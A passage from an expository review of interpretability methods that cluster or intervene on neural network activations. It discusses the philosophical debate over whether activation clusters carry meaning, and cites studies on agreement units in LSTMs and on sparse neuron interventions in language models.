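| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.1% | 45.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.2% | 39.8% | 7.0% |

Regions with names such as "month names", "past tense verbs" and "prepositions and conjunctions" look much like the clusters in BERT. The share of syntactic regions stayed fairly high through the first half of Llama and the first two thirds of Qwen, and then mixed regions became more common. "Syntactic" is a loose label here because the labelling model's instructions included punctuation, formatting, word fragments and position in the sentence in that category. Specht and colleagues don't report checking the labels against human judgements or a tagged text.

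Despite its title, the paper didn't test whether a single direction would miss these regions. It used the regions to compare layers, by checking whether pairs of tokens grouped together in one layer were also grouped together in another. Neighbouring layers stood out more clearly on this measure than on the alternatives. In the table of layer comparisons, a layer's best-scoring neighbour was on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for its row, compared with 1.9 using 512 principal components and 1.3 using linear centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of overall similarity between two sets of vectors. In Qwen3 8B, the regions also revealed groups of similar layers that linear kernel alignment blurred together, but principal components, a linear method, revealed such groups too.

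The measure generalises the plain Rand index and does not correct for chance. It also treats two tokens as fully similar if neither belongs to any region, which matters when more than half the tokens are unassigned. One could find out what single directions miss by training a linear classifier to recognise each region and examining the regions on which it fails. The classifier may still separate a curved region easily.

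A comparison of English and Mandarin includes a better control, randomly paired sentences. The researchers found regions in text from both languages, then measured how much an English sentence and its Mandarin translation fell into the same ones. In Qwen3 4B the overlap was 0.245 for translations and 0.196 for random pairs, which may overlap because of shared punctuation and sentence structure. The difference was 0.049 for this model, 0.024 for Llama and only 0.001 for GPT-2, whose training text was mostly English. Some regions in the multilingual models therefore seem to group tokens by meaning across languages, but most of the raw overlap does not depend on the sentences being translations.

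### Choosing a method for a linguistic question

In *The mice were asleep*, the word *mice* is a noun, a plural, a name for an animal and part of the subject. K-means has to put it in just one cluster, and which one depends on the largest differences in the data. Clustering is therefore useful for finding which distinctions are most prominent in a layer, especially when the linguist doesn't want to fix the categories beforehand. Density-based clustering works well for categories that form separate patches, such as the names of the months, if the analyst can accept many unassigned words.

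A direction works better than clustering for a contrast that the linguist can name in advance, such as singular and plural or past and present. It can reveal a distinction that accounts for 1% of the variance, and it can be tested on new words and sentence structures. Finding the direction requires labelled examples, and the test words should differ from the training words so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising vocabulary.

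Sparse features are most useful when categories overlap and the linguist wants to see what a broad label covers. For instance, the adjective group also responds to nouns, which a single accuracy score for adjectives would not show. The number of features in a group is a poor measure of how finely a model divides a category, since it varies with the layer and probably with the training run. The model also may not use every feature that marks a category. In a small model, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that changing the features active on plural nouns affected the verb for only some of those features.

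## Whether clusters show what a network represents

A network can mark plural nouns with features it doesn't use to choose a verb, and its clusters can likewise reflect distinctions it doesn't use. Philosophers have argued about whether clusters show what a network represents since shortly after NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. Paul Churchland proposed that the arrangement of points in a network's activation space gives those points their meaning. If he is right, a cluster tree shows roughly what the network's states mean.

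### Meaning as position

Churchland argued in 1989 that two activation vectors are alike in meaning to the extent that they lie close together. The vector for *dog* would then get its meaning from its position relative to the vectors for *cat*, *wolf* and everything else. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list evidence that fits this idea. People largely agree about which things are similar, they recognise a word faster just after a related one, and they find some members of a category more typical than others.

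The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in a 1992 book that a position means nothing until someone says what the dimensions stand for. In Churchland's example, a space of faces, neighbours look alike if one dimension is the width of the nose, but they may not if that dimension is the weight of the face's owner. So Churchland's theory explains the meaning of a point only by taking the meaning of the dimensions for granted.

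The problem gets worse when we compare two minds or two networks. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, imagine two people whose ideas of Nebraska differ only in that one also believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, a city the other has never heard of. One person's space has a dimension that the other's lacks, and Churchland's theory gives no way to determine how similar their ideas are. Two networks with different numbers of hidden units, or with different inputs, seem to be in the same position, because they share no space in which to compare their contents.

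### Colour networks with different inputs

Laakso and Cottrell answered that the dimensions don't have to match. If content depends on relative position, comparing the distances between points is enough. They considered comparing cluster trees, but knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two trees are. So they took $m$ stimuli, computed all $m(m-1)/2$ distances between hidden activation vectors in each network, and correlated the two lists.

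Suppose a network with one hidden unit places red, yellow and blue at 0, 1 and 4. A second network, with two hidden units, places the same colors at (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (4.8, 6.4).

| Pair | Distance in the first network | Distance in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 1 | 2 |
| Yellow and blue | 3 | 6 |
| Red and blue | 4 | 8 |

The correlation is 1, although no unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or enlarging either space would not change the correlation.

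They trained their networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a list of light intensities at different wavelengths. They presented the samples in four codes, which they likened to the sense organs of different species.

| Code | Input units | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Intensities at 12 wavelengths, scaled to between 0 and 1 |
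| Binary | 96 | The same intensities as eight-digit binary numbers |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each intensity as a bump of activation over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's place in a list sorted by colour |

In the first experiment, they trained five networks with three hidden units on each code. Correlations between networks with the same code but different starting weights were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with the real, binary and Gaussian codes were above 0.8, and correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

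The agreement between networks using the first three codes is less impressive than it looks, because the codes themselves were similar, which Laakso and Cottrell hadn't expected. Distances between inputs in the real and Gaussian codes had a correlation of nearly 1, and distances in the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential code was almost unrelated to the others, so it is the real test of whether networks with different inputs end up alike.

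The second experiment used only two codes, the real code, now with all 61 original intensities, and a variant of the sequential code. The networks had 1 to 10 hidden units. Those with 1 or 2 failed to learn the task, and the table covers the rest.

| Comparison | Real code | Sequential code |
|---|---|---|
| Between networks with different numbers of hidden units | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Between hidden layer and input | 0.232 | 0.333 |

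The size of the hidden layer hardly mattered, and the hidden layers weren't copies of the input. But the correlation between networks with different codes was only about 0.3, no higher than the correlation between a sequential network and its own input. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to the shorter training in this experiment. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for networks with different inputs comes mainly from the first experiment. They still conclude that their measure works however the inputs are encoded. They published a longer account in 2000, and Churchland welcomed the work as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore.

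### What similar distances leave open

Every network learned the same five colour labels, and the labels alone could produce most of the agreement. With five categories of equal size, about a fifth of all pairs belong to the same category. Suppose the distance between two samples is larger by 1 when their categories differ, and suppose all other variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is unrelated between the two networks. The expected correlation is then

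$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1^2}{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.17} \approx 0.94$$

These two networks match only in which samples share a label. Correlating only the distances within each category would show whether real networks also match in finer detail, such as which reds are closest to each other.

Even a perfect correlation between the distances in two networks doesn't determine what any single point represents. If red, yellow and blue lie at −1, 0 and 1 in one network and at 1, 0 and −1 in another, all the distances match, yet the state at 1 corresponds to blue in the first and red in the second. Laakso and Cottrell sensibly avoid confusion by labelling each point with the stimulus that caused it, but the content then depends partly on the link to the stimulus. Fodor and Lepore raise the same objection to Churchland. They ask why, if causal links to the world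 give the dimensions their meaning, such links shouldn't give the concept *dog* its meaning directly, regardless of its position.

Fodor and Lepore's main reply to Laakso and Cottrell's experiment is that a neural space isn't a semantic space. The dimensions of a neural space are units, while those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness. They compare asking how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states to asking how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers. They think the question about brains is reasonable but isn't about meaning.

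Another of their arguments does not apply to this measure. They describe a person who agrees with you that rocks are hard and heavy but also thinks that rocks are livelier than turtles. Placing your smaller space inside this person's larger one would hide the disagreement. Laakso and Cottrell's method uses all the dimensions of both spaces instead of placing one inside the other. The odd closeness of rocks to living things would therefore lower the correlation, provided the stimuli included some living things. The general objection remains, though, because someone still has to argue that similar distances amount to similar meanings.

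Comparisons of distances have since become common. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed them as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computer models, and Chrupała and colleagues used the method on speech networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that the method can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. For example, if all the plural nouns in a test set name animals and all the singular ones name tools, a network that groups words by number and one that groups them by meaning could produce much the same distances.

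### Whether a cluster does any work

The philosopher William Ramsey raised a different objection in 1997, arguing that a cluster found by an analyst need not explain anything the network does. NETtalk and Elman's network would produce the same outputs whether or not anyone had clustered their activations. The speech model with a built-in codebook is different, because its clusters are part of the computation.

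In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) argues that connectionist networks represent things. His doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), sets out an earlier version of the argument in detail. He thinks earlier accounts went wrong by looking for the meaning of single units, and proposes that the vehicles of content, the physical states that carry meaning, are clusters in activation space.

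His first reason is that nearby hidden states have similar effects on the next layer. If $V$ is the matrix of weights to that layer, the inputs it receives from two states $h$ and $h'$ differ by $V(h - h')$, which is small when the states are close, unless the weights are large. But states with the same effect aren't necessarily close, since $V(h - h')$ can be zero even when $h$ and $h'$ are far apart.

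His second reason concerns new inputs. A list of weights and activations fully determines a network's response to a new input, but Shea thinks it doesn't explain why the response is so often correct. Clusters explain this, and therefore have content, if four conditions hold:

1. The network responds correctly to inputs that differ from those it learned from.
2. The new inputs produce hidden states in the existing clusters.
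3. They do so because they share some property with the earlier inputs in that cluster.
4. That property matters for the task.

The cluster then represents the property that its inputs share and that inputs in other clusters lack. Shea excludes artificial properties such as "red or blue or green or yellow", which would fit many clusters equally well. He also points out that a cluster can misrepresent. If NETtalk's state for the *y* in a new word such as *yonder* fell among the vowels, the network would be treating a consonant as a vowel.

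This content is second-hand, as Shea acknowledges, because the hidden clusters get it from the network's outputs, which get it from the people who built the network. The third condition also has a gap. Shea argues that an explanation can't rely on the input patterns, because new inputs have new patterns. But a new word in NETtalk is a new combination of familiar letters, and an *a* in the middle position always activates the same input unit. Overlap between inputs could therefore put some new words in the right cluster without any property of the sound playing a role.

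### The Reber network as a test

The network that learned Reber's artificial grammar is a good test of both views, because the grammar determines which states a correct network must distinguish. The version with three hidden units does well on Shea's conditions. It handled new strings correctly, and its clusters matched the grammar's nodes, which determine what can come next and can't be identified from the current letter alone. It probably meets the second condition, but this is less certain because Servan-Schreiber and colleagues didn't cluster the new strings separately.

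"The state is in the cluster for node 3" explains why a short familiar string and a long new one both allow the same continuations. As Ramsey's objection suggests, one could still predict every output from the weights and the three activations without mentioning nodes, but that account would be different for every string and every set of starting weights.

The argument doesn't extend to everything in the tree, however, and it leaves out something the tree hardly shows.

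| Distinction | How it appears in the tree | Does the task require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Node of the grammar | Main clusters, with three hidden units | Yes |
| Path taken to the same node | Subgroups within a cluster | No |
| First letter, when the last letter has to match it | Small shifts between neighbouring states | Yes |

Ramsey's objection applies to the subgroups for different paths, which are easy to see but don't help the network apply the grammar. The experiment with matching first and last letters is harder for Shea's theory to explain, because the differences the network relied on for the first letter were too small to stand out as clusters. The theory can account for this by allowing finer levels of grouping where differences within a cluster affect later processing, but then an analyst can't determine which level to use from the tree alone.

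The number of hidden units causes another difficulty. With 15 hidden units, some nodes had several clusters each, and the network's predictions were no worse. Shea wants an explanation that carries over between networks trained on the same task. He could say that several clusters have the same content, but then someone would have to group the clusters by what they do. Kolen's objection makes this difficulty more pressing, since states that start close together can later diverge.

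### Moving a state from one cluster to another

An intervention tests directly what a cluster does. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the mean activation vectors of two clusters, and let $d = \bar b - \bar a$. A researcher can move a state $h$ from the first cluster towards the second by replacing it with

$$h' = h + d$$

or erase the difference between the clusters with

$$h' = h - \frac{(h - m) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar a + \bar b)$$

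which leaves the state equally far from both means. The network then carries on from $h'$, and the researcher checks whether its output changes as the category predicts.

Nodes 1 and 3 of Reber's grammar allow the same next letters, but after an X, a string that was at node 1 must continue with S or X, and one that was at node 3 must continue with T or V. If the network uses its clusters for these nodes, moving a state from the node 1 cluster to the node 3 cluster should barely affect its next prediction. But after the network reads an X, it should predict T or V instead of S or X. A researcher who checked only the first prediction would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the clusters.

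Replacing the whole hidden state with one recorded at node 3 would prove little. In this network, the output and the next hidden state depend on the past only through the current hidden state, so the network would have to continue as if it were at node 3. The test is more informative if the researcher calculates $d$ from some strings and applies it to others, because it shows whether the average difference between the clusters is enough to make the network continue that way.

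A rough formula shows why visible clusters and useful ones can come apart. If $g_i$ is the amount by which an output changes when unit $i$ rises slightly, then

$$\text{squared distance between the means} = \sum_i d_i^2, \qquad \text{change in output} \approx \sum_i g_i d_i$$

Suppose two clusters differ by 10 on one unit and by 1 on another, and the output depends only on the second unit, with a weight of 2. The first unit then contributes 100 of the total squared distance of 101 between the clusters, but the second produces the entire difference of 2 in the output.

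The results of an intervention also need careful interpretation. If the output doesn't change, the network may encode the same information elsewhere. If the output does change, the reason may be only that the shift pushed the activations to values they never normally take. A good control is a shift of the same size between two clusters that differ in some other category, which should change the output in a different way.

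### Two units for singular and plural

Giulianelli and colleagues had already improved a recurrent network's verb agreement by shifting its activations. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues traced agreement in the same kind of task to individual units in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). They tested units instead of clusters, but their test shows unusually clearly what the network uses. The network had two layers of 650 units and had been trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb the higher probability, for example *greets* over *greet* after *the boy near the cars*.

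Two units in the second layer stood out. The table shows percentage accuracy on 600 sentences of each type, where guessing would give 50%. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Example | All units on | "Plural" unit off | "Singular" unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
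| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Switching off one unit harmed agreement only with plural subjects, and switching off the other harmed it only with singular ones. If the harm had come merely from the activation being unusual, the network would probably have made mistakes with both. Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held when they retrained the model with different starting weights and settings.

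In short sentences such as *the boys greet*, neither unit mattered much. To find out why, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the subject's number from all the other units when the network processed the subject. They then applied it to later words in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. It worked well for a few words, but at the second noun its score fell to about 0, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that singular and plural are reversed. Most of the network now encoded the number of the nearest noun, while the two special units still encoded the subject's.

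This makes cluster trees an unreliable guide to the grammar a network represents. If all 650 units in the layer varied equally, two of them would account for about 0.3% of the squared distance between states. A clustering by number would therefore probably group the state after *the boy near the cars* with the plurals, because most of the units indicate plural. The network still chose *greets* 87% of the time, but with the singular unit turned off, it did little better than chance.

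### Grouping concepts by the neurons that produce them

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (July 2026), Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues reversed the usual procedure by first finding interventions that change what a model writes and then clustering those interventions.

Their method starts from the difference between two means, much like the test of a cluster. For every neuron in the model's attention heads (the parts that bring in information from other words), they subtracted its average activation on examples without the desired behaviour from its average on examples with it. They multiplied this difference by an estimate of the neuron's effect on the output, $g_i d_i$ in the notation above, and kept the neurons with the largest products. They then adjusted both the selection and the strength of each change step by step. This matters because the estimates are rough.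 When they tested some of the 16 most promising neurons for translating English into French, a few made the correct answer less likely.

On twelve small tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list, they changed 64 neurons in models that had received no examples of the task. Average accuracy rose from 1–28% to 86–98%, depending on the model and the type of task. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was right.

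For the clustering, the study used short descriptions of concepts from sparse autoencoder features, such as "references to musical instruments or compositions". For each concept, it searched for 256 neurons that would make Gemma 2, Google's 9-billion-parameter model, bring the concept into its answers, and another language model judged the results. The study kept 150 concepts for which this worked well enough and compared their sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number found in either.

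Hierarchical clustering with average linkage gave 26 clusters covering 135 of the concepts and left 15 unassigned. Ernst and colleagues found most clusters coherent in meaning. One combines court orders, legal terminology and political language, and another combines food, music and social gatherings. Some are closer to grammar, such as one that groups personal pronouns with direct speech and conversational phrases. Others are hard to make sense of, including one where past-tense verbs appear with real estate, cities and particle physics.

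Some of the overlap is not specific to any concept. The same 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the interventions, whether the concept was grammatical or about a subject. Two sets that shared only these 81 would have a similarity of $81/431 \approx 0.19$. The clusters must therefore come from the other neurons and from differences in which of the 81 are missing.

Each set of neurons can make the model write about its concept, so these clusters are linked to behaviour in a way that clusters of activations usually aren't. But a set that can make a model write about courts isn't necessarily the one the model uses when it does so unprompted. Testing that would require switching the neurons off, as Lakretz and colleagues did.

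The grouping could also come from similarities among the example texts. The researchers chose each set of neurons to make 72 texts about a concept more likely, and texts about court orders share many words with texts about legal terminology. Clustering the word counts of those texts would show how much of the tree can be reproduced without the model. One could test a cluster by changing only the neurons that its members share and other clusters lack. If the legal cluster reflects more than similar texts, those neurons should make legal language more likely in general, including on legal topics that none of the 72-text sets covered.
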